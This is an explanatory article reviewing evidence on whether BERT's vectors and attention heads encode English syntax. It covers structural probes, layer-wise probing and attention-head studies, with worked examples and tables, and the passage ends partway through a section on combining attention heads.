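# Does BERT Know Syntax? The Conflicting Evidence on Grammatical Structure and Shortcuts

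## What BERT is and why its grammar is disputed

BERT (Bidirectional Encoder Representations from Transformers) is a language model, a neural network trained on a large body of text to estimate which words fit a given context. Four researchers at Google released it in October 2018. The network turns text into vectors, which are lists of numbers that other software can use to answer questions, sort reviews or judge whether one sentence follows from another. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) reported the best results to date on eleven such tasks. They also published their code and the trained models, so other researchers could study how the network worked.

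Many researchers wanted to know whether BERT had learned English grammar from its training text, which was plain prose with no labels for nouns, subjects or clauses.

### From words to vectors

BERT first splits its input into tokens from a fixed vocabulary of 30,000 whole words and word fragments. A common word is usually one token, and a rare word is usually several. BERT also adds a special marker before the text and a separator marker after each sentence. Each token's starting vector is the sum of three learned vectors, which represent the token itself, its position, and whether it belongs to the first or second of two input sentences. Word order enters the network only through the position vector. Without it, "the dog chases the cat" and "the cat chases the dog" would produce the same vectors.

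The starting vectors pass through a stack of layers, a design known as a transformer encoder. Each layer contains several attention heads, which mix information between tokens. A head computes three new vectors for every token: a query, a key and a value. To update token i, it multiplies the query of i with the key of every token j and turns the results into weights that add up to one:

weight(i, j) = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d)

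Here d is the number of entries in each query and key vector, and the sum runs over all tokens m. The head's output for token i is the average of all the value vectors, weighted by these attention weights. If the weight from "are" to "keys" is large, the value vector of "keys" contributes heavily to the head's output for "are". The layer combines the outputs of its heads, passes the result through another small network, and produces one new vector per token for the next layer.

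BERT-base has 12 layers with 12 heads each, vectors of 768 numbers, and 110 million parameters, which are the values adjusted during training. BERT-large has 24 layers with 16 heads each, vectors of 1,024 numbers, and 340 million parameters. Each word has a different vector at each layer, so it has 12 in BERT-base, and findings about what BERT encodes usually apply to particular layers.

### Pre-training and fine-tuning

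In pre-training, the first of BERT's two training stages, Devlin and colleagues ran the network over 800 million words of books and 2.5 billion words of English Wikipedia, mainly on a fill-in-the-blank exercise. The procedure picks 15% of the tokens at random, and the network has to predict them from the context on both sides. Because the network reads in both directions, information about a visible target could pass into the vectors of its neighbours and back, so the target needs to be hidden. The procedure replaces 80% of the chosen tokens with a mask marker and 10% with random tokens, and leaves the other 10% unchanged. It doesn't mask them all because the marker never appears in later use, and the network should not depend on seeing it. At each chosen position, an output layer computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and training adjusts the parameters to make the original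 token more probable.

BERT was also trained to tell whether one sentence really followed another in the source text. RoBERTa (2019), a close relative, drops this task and changes other training settings. DeBERTa (2020) keeps information about words separate from information about their positions inside the attention heads. All three are BERT-style models, meaning transformer encoders that learn by filling in masked words from context on both sides.

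Fine-tuning adapts the pre-trained network to one task with labelled examples. One such task is natural language inference (NLI), which is judging whether one sentence follows from another. For example, "A man is playing a guitar" implies that a man is making music, but not that he is on a stage. BERT reads both sentences as one sequence, and a small new output layer computes the probability of each possible label from the final vector of the opening marker. Training changes all the parameters, both BERT's and the new layer's. BERT-large reached 86.7% accuracy on MNLI, the main English dataset for the task, which has about 392,000 training pairs. This was 4.6 points above the previous best.

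Kulmizev and Nivre (2022), in *Schrödinger's tree*, insist on treating a fine-tuned model as a different model from the original, because fine-tuning overwrites the weights. They argue that a fine-tuned model's accuracy on an inference task cannot in principle measure what the original language model knew about syntax. Much of the evidence that BERT knows syntax comes from the pre-trained network, and much of the evidence against it comes from fine-tuned versions, so some of the apparent contradiction may come from comparing different models.

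### What syntax adds to word order

Syntax is the way words combine into phrases and sentences. Linguists hold that a sentence has a hierarchical structure as well as a word order, which is easiest to see when a sentence is ambiguous. In "she saw the man with the telescope", either she or the man has the telescope. The words and their order are the same in both readings, so the difference must lie in how the words group together. Word order, endings, and function words such as "to" and "of" all help signal this structure, and languages rely on them to different degrees. For example, English marks subject and object mainly by position, while Finnish marks them mainly by case endings.

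The standard example in research on language models is "The keys to the cabinet are on the table". The verb is plural because its subject, "keys", is plural, even though the singular noun "cabinet" comes right before the verb. A dependency tree shows this structure by linking each word to the word it depends on. The verb "are" is at the top, "keys" depends on "are" as its subject, "to" depends on "keys", and "cabinet" depends on "to". "Keys" is therefore only one link from the verb in the tree, although it is four words away in the sentence, while "cabinet" is three links away.

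A constituency tree shows the same sentence as phrases nested inside phrases. "The cabinet" is inside "to the cabinet", which is inside "the keys to the cabinet", and that whole phrase combines with "are on the table". Most of the work on BERT uses dependency trees, though linguists disagree on how to draw them. Some schemes put "table" at the top of this sentence's tree because they rank content words above function words, and the choice of scheme can change an experiment's results.

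*Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* (Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg, 2016) made subject-verb agreement a standard test. Linzen and his colleagues trained an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a sentence one word at a time, to predict whether the next verb would be singular or plural. It erred in only 0.83% of cases from Wikipedia. But a version that saw only the common nouns erred in just 4.2%, so most agreement in ordinary text can be solved with hardly any syntax. The informative cases contain an attractor, a noun between the subject and verb that differs from the subject in number, such as "cabinet" in "the keys to the cabinet are". A rule such as "agree with the most recent noun" fails whenever that noun is an attractor. When the last noun before the verb was an attractor, the full network's error rate rose to about 6% and the nouns-only version's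 rose to 46%.

An LSTM trained only to predict the next word did worse than chance on the hard agreement cases. Linzen and colleagues concluded that word prediction was too weak a training signal for learning such dependencies. BERT was trained almost entirely on word prediction, so its results on agreement attracted attention.

### Where researchers look for grammar

Researchers have four main sources of evidence. One is BERT's internal vectors. A probe is a small model trained to predict a linguistic property, such as a word's part of speech, from these vectors, and the structural probe predicts whole dependency trees. If a probe succeeds on sentences it wasn't trained on, the information is in some sense recoverable from the vectors. Another source is the attention weights, which researchers check for heads that regularly link, for example, verbs to their objects or nouns to their articles.

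BERT's word predictions can be used to test its grammar without extra training. The experimenter takes a minimal pair, two sentences that differ in one detail and only one of which is grammatical, and compares the probabilities BERT gives them. For the sentence about the keys, the experimenter masks the verb and checks whether BERT gives "are" a higher probability than "is". The test is clean but limited, as Kulmizev and Nivre point out, because English agreement is nearly always a choice between two forms, so guessing already scores 50%, and because success shows that BERT has mastered one grammatical relation, not a whole grammar.

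The remaining source of evidence is performance on downstream tasks, the practical tasks people fine-tune BERT to do. Experimenters scramble the input to see whether accuracy falls, or supply parse trees to see whether it rises. They also build test sets on which shortcuts fail. A shortcut is a decision rule based on surface cues that works on a particular dataset but not on the task in general. In one such test set, HANS, three simple syntactic rules of thumb give the wrong answer.

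### The conflict in the 2020 survey

This research soon acquired a name, BERTology. *A Primer in BERTology* (Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky, 2020) surveyed over 150 studies of the model. Rogers recalled in *When BERT Plays The Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning*, published in The Gradient, that the first version covered about 40 in February 2020 and that the team stopped adding papers in August, when they ran out of journal pages. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) found 337 articles on syntax in transformer models, with BERT alone accounting for 30% of the results.

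Rogers and colleagues first reviewed the evidence that BERT knows syntax. Probes had recovered dependency trees from its vectors, and its word predictions respected agreement, even in meaningless sentences and across distracting clauses. But Rogers and colleagues wrote that these claims "are belied by" evidence that BERT does not understand negation and is insensitive to malformed input. They reported that its predictions did not change when experimenters shuffled the words, cut sentences short or removed subjects and objects. Either BERT's syntactic knowledge is incomplete, they suggested, or BERT does not need it to solve its tasks. They thought the second explanation more likely, because another team had given BERT extra training as a parser and seen little difference on downstream tasks.

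The survey cites Ettinger (2019), *What BERT is not*, as its evidence of insensitivity, but overstates what she found. One of her tests has 34 short passages with the last word missing. In one passage, a man catches a pass and scores a touchdown, and the next sentence says he enjoyed nothing more than a good game of ____. BERT-large's top guess was the expected word in 35.3% of the passages. When Ettinger shuffled the first sentence, the figure fell to 17.4%, and cutting most of the second sentence had about the same effect. She concluded that BERT does use word order. BERT still got some items right after the shuffling, many of them because a single word such as "touchdown" gave the answer away. In another test, she replaced subject and object nouns with generic words, which had little effect on BERT-base's top guesses but cut BERT-large's top-five accuracy from 37.5% to 14.8%.

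BERT does fail on simple negation. Given "A robin is not a" and a blank, both sizes of BERT assigned "bird" a higher probability than "tree", and they made the same kind of error on every simple negated sentence in the set. This is mainly a failure of meaning, because a parser can produce a correct syntax tree for "A robin is not a bird" without information about whether the sentence is true. Ettinger also found that in a small set of more natural sentences, such as ones about how hard it is to quit smoking, BERT-large favoured the true completion in all the negated cases. She suspected that such statements were more frequent in the training text.

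So the survey's example is a poor fit for its argument. The evidence still conflicts, though, because later experiments found that fine-tuned models were much less sensitive to scrambled text. Kulmizev and Nivre compare the resulting literature to Schrödinger's cat, since syntax appears to be both dead and alive inside the same model.

### Four positions

Some researchers hold that BERT learned syntax. They argue that to predict a masked verb reliably, a network must identify whether the subject is singular or plural, and that finding the subject among other nouns requires something like a syntax tree. Enough training on masked words could therefore produce an approximation of grammatical structure. On this view, BERT could have learned syntax without being a perfect parser or following any particular linguistic theory.

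Others explain BERT's success by surface cues. *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis* (2021) attributes success on downstream tasks "mostly" to statistics about which words occur together. In its experiment, models pre-trained on sentences with shuffled words still did well on many tasks after ordinary fine-tuning. This is direct evidence about what the tasks require, but weaker evidence about what a model learns from text in normal order, since such a model might represent syntax trees even if its success on the tasks doesn't depend on them.

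A more sceptical position is that current methods cannot settle whether BERT has learned syntax. A probe has its own parameters and is trained on annotated trees, so some of the structure it seems to find in BERT may come from the probe itself. Word-prediction tests avoid that problem, but Rogers objects in The Gradient that they reveal little about fine-tuned BERT, the form most people use. Task scores are also inconclusive, because when a dataset can be solved by shortcuts, a model that uses one may still have learned the grammar.

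The last position is that BERT encodes syntax but often doesn't use it. On this view, the favourable findings about the pre-trained network and the unfavourable ones about its behaviour on tasks are both correct. Information is encoded if it can be recovered from the vectors, and used if changing it changes the output. For example, BERT's vector for "are" might encode that its subject is "keys", while a version fine-tuned for inference decides by counting the words that two sentences share. Testing this requires altering the vectors and checking whether the answer changes.

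## Evidence that BERT's word vectors encode sentence structure

Recovering a sentence's dependency tree from BERT's word vectors is difficult because a tree is a set of links between words, while the vectors are points in a space with hundreds of dimensions. Distance can be measured in both, so Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, tested whether words that are close in the tree are also close in BERT's vector space after a linear transformation.

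### The structural probe

The tree distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them in the sentence's dependency tree. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, Hewitt's explanation of the method, uses the sentence "The chef who went to the store was out of food". "Store" comes right before "was", but the chef was out of food. "Chef" is at distance 1 from "was" because it is the verb's subject, while "store" is at distance 4, by way of "to", "went" and "chef". The distances between all pairs of words determine the tree, except for the direction of its links, because any two words at distance 1 are directly linked.

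BERT's vectors also carry information about meaning and position, so there is no reason for the raw distance between two of them to match the tree. The probe therefore multiplies every vector by a matrix B, which can stretch, shrink, rotate or drop directions in the space. If hᵢ is BERT's vector for word i at some layer, the probe's squared distance between words i and j is

‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² = (B(hᵢ − hⱼ))ᵀ (B(hᵢ − hⱼ))

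The probe subtracts one vector from the other, multiplies the difference by the matrix B, and adds up the squares of the resulting numbers. It uses the same B for every pair of words in every sentence, and the entries of B are its only parameters.

To find B, Hewitt and Manning used the Penn Treebank, a collection of Wall Street Journal text with annotated trees, which they converted to dependency trees. They kept BERT's parameters fixed and adjusted B to minimise

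Σₛ (1 / |s|²) Σᵢ,ⱼ | d(i, j) − ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² |

Here d(i, j) is the tree distance, s runs over the training sentences, and |s| is the number of words in a sentence. Each term in the inner sum is the error on one pair of words. A sentence has |s|² pairs, so dividing by |s|² keeps long sentences from dominating the total.

Hewitt and Manning matched tree distance to the squared distance because this worked better in practice, and they left the reason open. One possible reason is that ordinary distances can't match some trees exactly. Suppose a verb has three dependents, each one link from the verb and two links from the other dependents. Two points at distance 1 from the verb and 2 from each other must lie on exactly opposite sides of it, and three points can't all be opposite one another. Squared distances avoid this problem. If each link is a step of length 1 in its own perpendicular direction,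 then by Pythagoras's theorem two words n links apart are at squared distance n.

For a new sentence, the probe predicts a distance between each pair of words. The predicted tree is the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the words with the lowest total distance. One way to build it is to link the closest pair first, then the next closest, and so on, skipping any link that would close a loop. The undirected unlabelled attachment score (UUAS) is the share of the correct tree's links that the predicted tree contains, ignoring their direction and grammatical label.

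### A worked example

The sentence "Dogs that bark bite" has three links in its tree: dogs–bite, dogs–bark and that–bark. "Bark" and "bite" are next to each other in the sentence but two links apart in the tree.

Suppose BERT's vectors had only two numbers each, with (0, 0) for "dogs", (2, 2) for "that", (0, 1) for "bark" and (2, 0) for "bite". Suppose training produced a B that halves the first number and leaves the second unchanged. It moves "that" to (1, 2) and "bite" to (1, 0), while "dogs" and "bark" stay where they are.

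| Pair | Tree distance | Squared distance without B | Squared distance with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| dogs–bite | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| dogs–bark | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| that–bark | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| dogs–that | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| bark–bite | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| that–bite | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Without B, the errors over the six pairs add up to 17. The formula counts each pair in both orders and divides by 4² = 16, so the loss is 34/16, or about 2.1. With B, the errors add up to 5 and the loss is 10/16, or about 0.6.

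Without B, the spanning tree contains dogs–bark, dogs–bite and that–bite. Two of the three links are correct, so the UUAS is 67%. With B, dogs–bark and dogs–bite are linked first because they are at distance 1. The pairs bark–bite and that–bark are tied at distance 2, but bark–bite would close a loop, so the last link is that–bark. The UUAS is 100%, even though some of the distances are wrong. By comparison, linking each word to the next one would score 33%.

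A second probe, with its own matrix B, gives the tree's links their directions. Hewitt and Manning trained it so that the squared length of a word's transformed vector, ‖Bhᵢ‖², matches the word's depth, the number of links between it and the top of the tree. In the example, "bite" has depth 0, "dogs" 1, "bark" 2 and "that" 3. The deeper word of any linked pair is the dependent, so "dogs" depends on "bite".

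### Scores on the Penn Treebank

Hewitt and Manning compared BERT with ELMo, an earlier language model built from LSTMs, and with four baselines that should not be able to parse. One baseline links each word to the next. The other three start from ELMo's input vectors, which represent each word's spelling without any context. One uses these vectors unchanged, another replaces each with an average over the whole sentence that gives nearby words more weight, and the last passes them through an LSTM layer with random, untrained parameters.

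| Vectors | UUAS (%) | Distance correlation | Top word found (%) | Depth correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each word linked to the next | 48.9 | 0.58 | 2.9 | 0.27 |
| ELMo input vectors | 26.8 | 0.44 | 54.3 | 0.56 |
| Averaged input vectors | 51.7 | 0.61 | 54.3 | 0.56 |
| Untrained LSTM layer | 59.8 | 0.73 | 64.4 | 0.75 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0 | 0.83 | 86.5 | 0.87 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 | 0.85 | 88.0 | 0.87 |
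| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 | 0.86 | 89.4 | 0.88 |
| BERT-large, layer 16 | 81.7 | 0.87 | 90.1 | 0.89 |

The correlations compare the true and predicted rankings of distances and depths, so they test more of the structure than the links alone.

Linking each word to its neighbour recovers almost half of the tree, because many English words depend on the word beside them. The untrained LSTM is a more demanding comparison because it mixes context into each vector without having learned anything about language, and the probe still gets 59.8% from it. BERT-base scores 20 points higher than the untrained LSTM, and BERT-large almost 23. That gap is the main evidence that the structure comes from pre-training, though an untrained BERT would have been a closer comparison than an untrained LSTM.

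Even at the best score, more than one link in six is wrong. Hewitt and Manning expected that a deeper network would extract more accurate trees from the same vectors, but using one would have tested a weaker claim. Their probe can succeed only if a single linear transformation places all the words of a sentence at roughly the right distances from one another. Even so, some of the structure may come from the probe rather than the vectors.

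The structure also takes up few dimensions. When Hewitt and Manning limited the number of dimensions that B could produce, accuracy stopped improving at 64 or 128, while BERT-large's vectors have 1,024. This suggests that most of the space serves other purposes.

Hewitt also tried the probe on a few sentences in which more and more plural nouns separate a singular subject from its verb. The resulting trees contained errors that no parser would make, such as attaching "the" to a verb, but the subject and verb stayed close together. This mostly held even when he wrongly made the verb plural, so the probe was probably not just pairing the verb with whichever noun matched it in number.

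### Which layers hold which information

The structural probe works best on the middle layers. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, asked whether other kinds of linguistic information are also concentrated in particular layers. In the classical pipeline, which language software usually followed before neural networks, one program labelled parts of speech, the next used those labels to parse the sentence, and later ones identified who did what to whom.

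Their method, edge probing, puts many tasks into one format, in which a small classifier predicts a label for one or two stretches of a sentence. In "Pierre Vinken, 61 years old, will join the board", the label for "Pierre Vinken" might be "person", and the label for the pair "join" and "the board" might be "thing joined". The classifier uses the vectors of the words in those stretches, while BERT's parameters stay fixed. This is easier than the structural probe's task, because the experimenter selects the words and the classifier only has to label the relation between them.

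To locate a task in the network, Tenney and colleagues trained a series of classifiers for it. The first sees only BERT's input vectors, the next sees a weighted average of the input vectors and layer 1, and so on up the stack, with the weights learned in training. If S(ℓ) is the score of the classifier that sees everything up to layer ℓ, then S(ℓ) − S(ℓ−1) is the improvement that layer ℓ brings. The expected layer is the average layer number, weighted by these improvements:

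E = Σ ℓ · (S(ℓ) − S(ℓ−1)) / Σ (S(ℓ) − S(ℓ−1))

Both sums run from layer 1 to the top layer. For example, if a three-layer network scored 60 on its input vectors and then 80, 88 and 90, the improvements would be 20, 8 and 2. The expected layer would be (1 × 20 + 2 × 8 + 3 × 2) / 30 = 1.4. A low number means most of the improvement comes in the early layers.

The tasks followed the order of the old pipeline: part-of-speech labelling was lowest in the network, then parsing, recognising names of people and organisations, semantic roles (who did what to whom), and coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing).

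This order holds on average, but single sentences often depart from it. Tenney and colleagues followed the classifiers' predictions through the layers for "he smoked toronto in the playoffs with six hits". By layer 2 or 3, the classifier for semantic roles had identified Toronto as the thing being "smoked". The classifier for names changed its label for "toronto" from a place to an organisation, the sports team, only between layers 3 and 7, although names are supposed to be resolved before semantic roles. They concluded that BERT can use higher-level information to revise lower-level decisions, which a strict pipeline does not allow.

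### From word position to hierarchy

Lin, Tan and Frank (2019), in *Open Sesame*, looked for the point where BERT's word vectors shift from encoding word order to encoding structure. They trained a very simple classifier, which takes one word vector at a time, to pick out a sentence's main auxiliary verb. In all the training sentences, such as "the cat will sleep", the main auxiliary was also the first one, so the classifier could do well by learning either "the first auxiliary" or "the auxiliary of the main clause". The test sentences were like "the cat that can meow will sleep", where the first rule picks "can" and the second picks "will".

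Given vectors from layers 4 to 11 of BERT-base, the classifier chose "will" almost every time. With BERT-large, it was right more than 85% of the time past layer 5. Nothing in the training data favoured the structural rule, so the vectors must have made that rule the easier one to learn. This makes the result stronger evidence than a high score on ordinary test sentences.

Lin and colleagues also trained classifiers to find each word of a sentence from the second to the ninth. In BERT-base, these were nearly perfect on layers 1 to 3. From layer 4 they became much less accurate, especially for words further into the sentence. Information about position faded at about the depth where the main auxiliary became easy to find.

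Their test on subjects gave less clear results. After training on sentences such as "the bee can sting", where the subject is the first noun, the classifier had to find "bee" in "the queen bee can sting". It succeeded with the later layers of BERT-base but did worse than chance with BERT-large, which Lin and colleagues could not explain. With "the queen's bee can sting", it did poorly on both models. They suspected that the token "'s" caused this, because it can also be short for "is", which would make "queen" look like a subject. If so, BERT relies partly on local cues and does not represent the sentence as one consistent structure.

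Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah (2019), in *What does BERT learn about the structure of language?*, found a similar change at a similar depth by a different method. They built a sentence vector by combining each word's input vector with a vector for its role, and trained this construction to imitate BERT-base's vector for the whole sentence. In different versions, the role was the word's position from the left or the right, its place in a syntax tree, its place in a random tree, or nothing at all. Up to layer 4, word position did at least as well as real syntax trees. From layer 5 upwards, syntax trees gave the closest imitation, though the differences were modest. At the top layer, the error was 0.0278 with syntax trees, 0.0305 with left-to-right positions and 0.0340 with random trees.

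Jawahar and colleagues also compared vectors for short phrases such as "to demonstrate". In the lowest layers, phrases of the same type, such as verb phrases or noun phrases, clustered together. The match between clusters and phrase types, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.38 at layer 1 to 0.19 at layer 12. So the type of a short phrase is easiest to identify in the lowest layers, below those where whole-sentence trees are clearest.

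Jawahar and colleagues also tested each layer on subject-verb agreement, using a classifier that predicts the verb's number from the vector at its masked position. With no attractors, scores reached 95.7% at layer 8. With one attractor the best layer scored 75.7%, and with four it scored 48.9%, no better than guessing. They emphasise that harder sentences benefited from slightly deeper layers, 8 or 9, but the low scores are poor support for the idea that these vectors make the subject's number easy to find in hard cases. The scores measure how well a trained classifier does, and BERT's own choice of verb has to be tested separately.

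### How neat the pipeline is

Jawahar and colleagues tested BERT's layers on ten whole-sentence tasks and summarised the results as surface information in the bottom layers, syntax in the middle and meaning at the top. This became a common description of the model, but the scores support it only partly. The two surface tasks peak early, at layers 3 and 4, and the syntactic tasks peak at layers 6, 7 and 9. Of the five tasks classed as semantic, two peak at layers 6 and 7, two at layer 9, and only one at layer 12. The first two test whether the main clause's subject and object are singular or plural, which could just as well count as grammar. Scores on many of the tasks also vary little across layers. For example, the score for detecting a sentence's tense stays between 89.5% and 90.0% from layer 5 to layer 12.

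Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, re-examined both teams' experiments and found no conclusive support for a pipeline-like separation of layers. They found linguistic regularities in BERT, but argued that depth alone does not best explain them. Their own probe also accounted for token positions, training rounds and random seeds.

*What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) had also found that the pipeline looked less neat than in the original account, using a Dutch version of BERT and a multilingual one. In those models, the weights that classifiers gave to the layers mostly rose and fell smoothly, which suggests that information builds up and fades gradually, without sharp stages. The study also warns that such weights come from training data alone, so they do not show which layers matter for new sentences. Tenney and colleagues used such weights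 as a second measure, but their expected-layer measure avoids this problem if its scores come from sentences the classifier has not seen.

The broad order has more support than the idea of separate stages. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Echoes of BERT*, tested 25 models, from BERT to recent large language models, and again found syntax in earlier layers, semantics in middle layers and information about the wider discourse in later ones. But Jawahar and colleagues place syntax in the middle layers, so the labels are a better guide to relative order than to exact location.

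### Small phrases before whole clauses

*Derivational Probing* (2025) combines the structural probe with the expected layer to examine parts of parsing separately, whereas the comparisons above treat parsing as a single task with a single location. In "The concert caused a major stir", the links from "caused" to "concert" and "stir" form the main structure of the clause, and the links inside "the concert" and "a major stir" form the small phrases. For each layer, the study trains a structural probe on that layer and all earlier ones, scores the two groups of links separately, and uses each group's UUAS as S(ℓ) in the formula. It used 50,000 single-clause sentences from Wikipedia, with trees from an automatic parser.

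In both BERT-base and BERT-large, links inside subjects, objects and prepositional phrases had lower expected layers than links in the skeleton of the clause. BERT seems to assemble small phrases first and then connect them, which fits Jawahar and colleagues' finding that phrases cluster in early layers. But links inside a small phrase usually join words that are close together, so part of the difference may come from distance rather than the level of structure. In GPT-2, a language model that reads only from left to right, small phrases and clause skeletons emerged at about the same depth.

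The study then tested whether the timing matters for agreement. It compared 1,000 sentences such as "The senators behind the brilliant architect avoid spicy dishes" with versions in which the verb is "avoids". Each sentence's score combined the probabilities that BERT gave its words when they were masked one at a time. BERT-base scored the grammatical version higher in 984 cases and BERT-large in 983. In BERT-base's errors, the skeleton of the clause tended to form too early, before the subject phrase was complete, while in BERT-large's errors it tended to form late. In one example that BERT-large got right, the subject moved close to the verb around layer 5, and in one that it got wrong, this happened around layer 12.

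The study infers that there is a best time to connect the clause, but the evidence is weak. It rests on 16 errors in one model and 17 in the other, and the two models deviate in opposite directions. The errors that the study illustrates are also odd. In "The consultants behind the architects avoid spicy dishes", both nouns are plural, so an attractor did not cause the error. Even a rule of agreeing with the nearest noun would give the right verb.

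### Structure that dependency trees leave out

All the structural probes so far test for dependency trees, because researchers trained them on those trees. Many linguists believe that sentences have more structure than this. Minimalism, Noam Chomsky's framework, uses deeply nested constituency trees in which some positions contain no audible word. In this framework, a question word such as "what" starts next to its verb and moves to the front of the sentence.

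Kennedy (2025), in *Evidence of Hierarchically-Complex Syntactic Structure Within BERT's Word Representations*, looked for this extra structure using sentences that a dependency tree treats alike. In "What did you see him eat", "What did you expect him to eat" and "What did you think he ate", "what" is always the object of the last verb, at a tree distance of 1. On a Minimalist analysis, however, the embedded clause gets larger from the first sentence to the third, so "what" has moved across more structure. Kennedy ran 18,252 such questions, some with a further level of embedding, through Hewitt and Manning's existing probe for layer 16 of BERT-large. The probe was not trained to distinguish the three types, so any difference in its distances should come from BERT's vectors.

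The distance between "what" and the verb was clearly longer for full clauses such as "he ate" than for the other two types. The difference between "him eat" and "him to eat" is less certain. In Kennedy's statistical model, the basic coefficient for "him to eat" is negative, meaning a shorter distance, and the lengthening appears only through an interaction with the number of words between "what" and the verb. The analysis covers only the 4,034 questions (22% of the total) in which the probe linked "what" to the right verb. Kennedy allows that BERT may simply distinguish clauses with a tensed verb from those without one. That distinction would still be grammatical information beyond the dependency tree, but much less than a Minimalist analysis contains.

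Chen and Chin (2026), in *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, extended the idea with a prediction that is harder to explain by sentence length or complexity. They studied 13 Gemma-3, Llama-3, Mistral and Qwen models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, all of which read from left to right, unlike BERT-style models. They trained new structural probes for each model and measured the distance between the embedded subject and its verb, as in "him eat", "him to eat" and "he ate". The tree distance is 1 in every case.

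The distance was longer in "him to eat" and shorter in "he ate" than in "him eat", in all 13 models and at most layers. The extra word "to" could explain the first result but not the second, because the subject and verb are adjacent in both "him eat" and "he ate". More structure also does not always mean more distance, since "he ate" has more structure than "him eat" but a shorter distance. Chen and Chin explain the pattern with phases, which in Minimalism are sections of a sentence that the grammar completes as units. "He" and "ate" belong to a completed clause of their own, and Chen and Chin suggest that this draws the two vectors together. The effects are modest, at about 5% to 20% of the distance in "him eat".

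A simpler explanation is that "he" and "ate" are close because a tensed verb agrees with its subject. To test this, Chen and Chin replaced only the model's internal vector for the main verb, without changing the sentence. For example, they replaced the vector for "expect" with the one for "think". Phase theory predicts that this swap will bring the embedded subject and verb closer together and push "what" and the subject further apart, and that the reverse swap will do the opposite. All four predictions held in 8 of the 13 models. The experiment shows that changing one internal vector affects others, but it doesn't show whether the models' word predictions depend on the difference.

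These results are indirect evidence about BERT. They show that training on word prediction can produce distinctions that dependency trees do not mark, and make it less likely that Kennedy's result was an artifact of one probe. But the models are much larger than BERT and were trained on a different task, and nobody has reported the shorter distance in "he ate" for a BERT-style model.

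## What BERT's attention heads show about grammar

Attention heads are the only parts of BERT that move information between words. If the vector for "are" reflects that its subject is "keys", at least one head must have carried that information there. The heads' attention weights are also easy to inspect. *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) checked whether any of BERT-base's 144 heads regularly link the same words that a dependency tree links.

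### Attention as a guess about the tree

A word's "parent" is the word it depends on. The usual term is "head", but "parent" avoids confusion with attention heads. Clark and colleagues treated each attention head as a parser that needs no training, and took the other word that each word attended to most as its predicted parent. They ignored attention to BERT's special markers. Where BERT had split a word into several tokens, they summed the attention to those tokens and averaged the attention from them.

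Suppose a head updating "ball" in "the dog chased the ball" gives "chased" a weight of 0.6 and spreads the rest over the other words. The head's prediction is the word with the most weight, "chased", which is correct because "ball" is the object of "chased". Clark and colleagues also tested every head in the opposite direction, from parent to dependent.

A head may pick the right word without relying on grammar. In "chased the ball", "chased" is two words before "ball", so a head that always attended two words back would get it right. The same rule fails in "chased the red ball", where it picks "the". Clark and colleagues therefore compared the heads with the best fixed offset for each relation, such as "always pick the next word".

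### Heads that track single relations

In *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?* (2019), Htut, Phang and colleagues ran nearly the same test on BERT-large, which has 384 heads, and on RoBERTa, using different English sentences and a different annotation scheme. The table shows the percentage of links that the best head found for each relation. Clark and colleagues' scores are under BERT-base, and Htut and colleagues' are under BERT-large.

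| Relation | BERT-base, best head | BERT-base, fixed offset | BERT-large, best head | BERT-large, fixed offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article and noun | 94.3 | 51.7 | 96.3 | 56.7 |
| Object and verb | 86.8 | 40.0 | 86.4 | 40.5 |
| Auxiliary and main verb | 81.1 | 71.5 | 81.0 | 55.5 |
| Adjective and noun | 75.6 | 68.3 | 84.0 | 78.7 |
| Subject and verb | 58.5 | 45.5 | 60.7 | 40.4 |

The most impressive result is for objects, where one head in each model finds about 87% of them, more than twice as many as the best positional rule. The heads improve little on positional rules for adjectives, which usually come right before their noun. For noun compounds, the best head in BERT-base scored 70.4%, and the rule "pick the next word" scored 70.2%.

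The object heads' performance must come from pre-training. Both teams picked the best head for each relation after seeing the scores, and with hundreds of heads to choose from, some would do well by luck. But when Htut and colleagues tested a BERT-large with random, untrained parameters and just as many heads, its best head for objects scored only 12.9%.

One head also departs from the treebank's conventions by treating "'s" as the dependent in possessives, where the treebank marks the noun before it. Clark and colleagues counted the head's choice as correct. They take such disagreements as a sign that BERT's syntactic behaviour is a by-product of word prediction rather than a copy of a human scheme.

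### Why no single head yields a whole tree

The heads do much worse when scored on all relations at once. The best head in BERT-base finds the parent of 34.5% of words, while a baseline that always picks the next word finds 26.3%.

Htut and colleagues tried to extract a complete syntax tree from each head. They built a spanning tree, much as the structural probe does, but chose the links with the highest total attention weight. They even supplied the correct top word of each tree. The resulting trees were usually better than a baseline that links each word to its neighbour, but Htut and colleagues call the gap "not substantial". They concluded that some of BERT's heads specialise in particular relations, but no single head parses whole sentences.

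The good scores on single relations and the poor scores on whole trees are compatible. "The dog chased the ball" has four links: two between an article and its noun, one between subject and verb, and one between object and verb. A head that links articles to nouns perfectly finds only two of the four, and a perfect object head finds only one. Whole-tree scoring also requires predictions from specialist heads for words outside their relation. Clark and colleagues noticed that in BERT-base's object head, words other than nouns mostly attend to the separator marker. Both teams excluded the markers, so the predictions for those words depend on the small weights that are left.

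If the syntax is spread over many heads, combining them should recover more of it. Clark and colleagues trained a probe that estimates the probability that word i is the parent of word j from all n heads together:

p(i | j) ∝ exp( Σₖ (wₖ αᵏᵢⱼ + uₖ αᵏⱼᵢ) )

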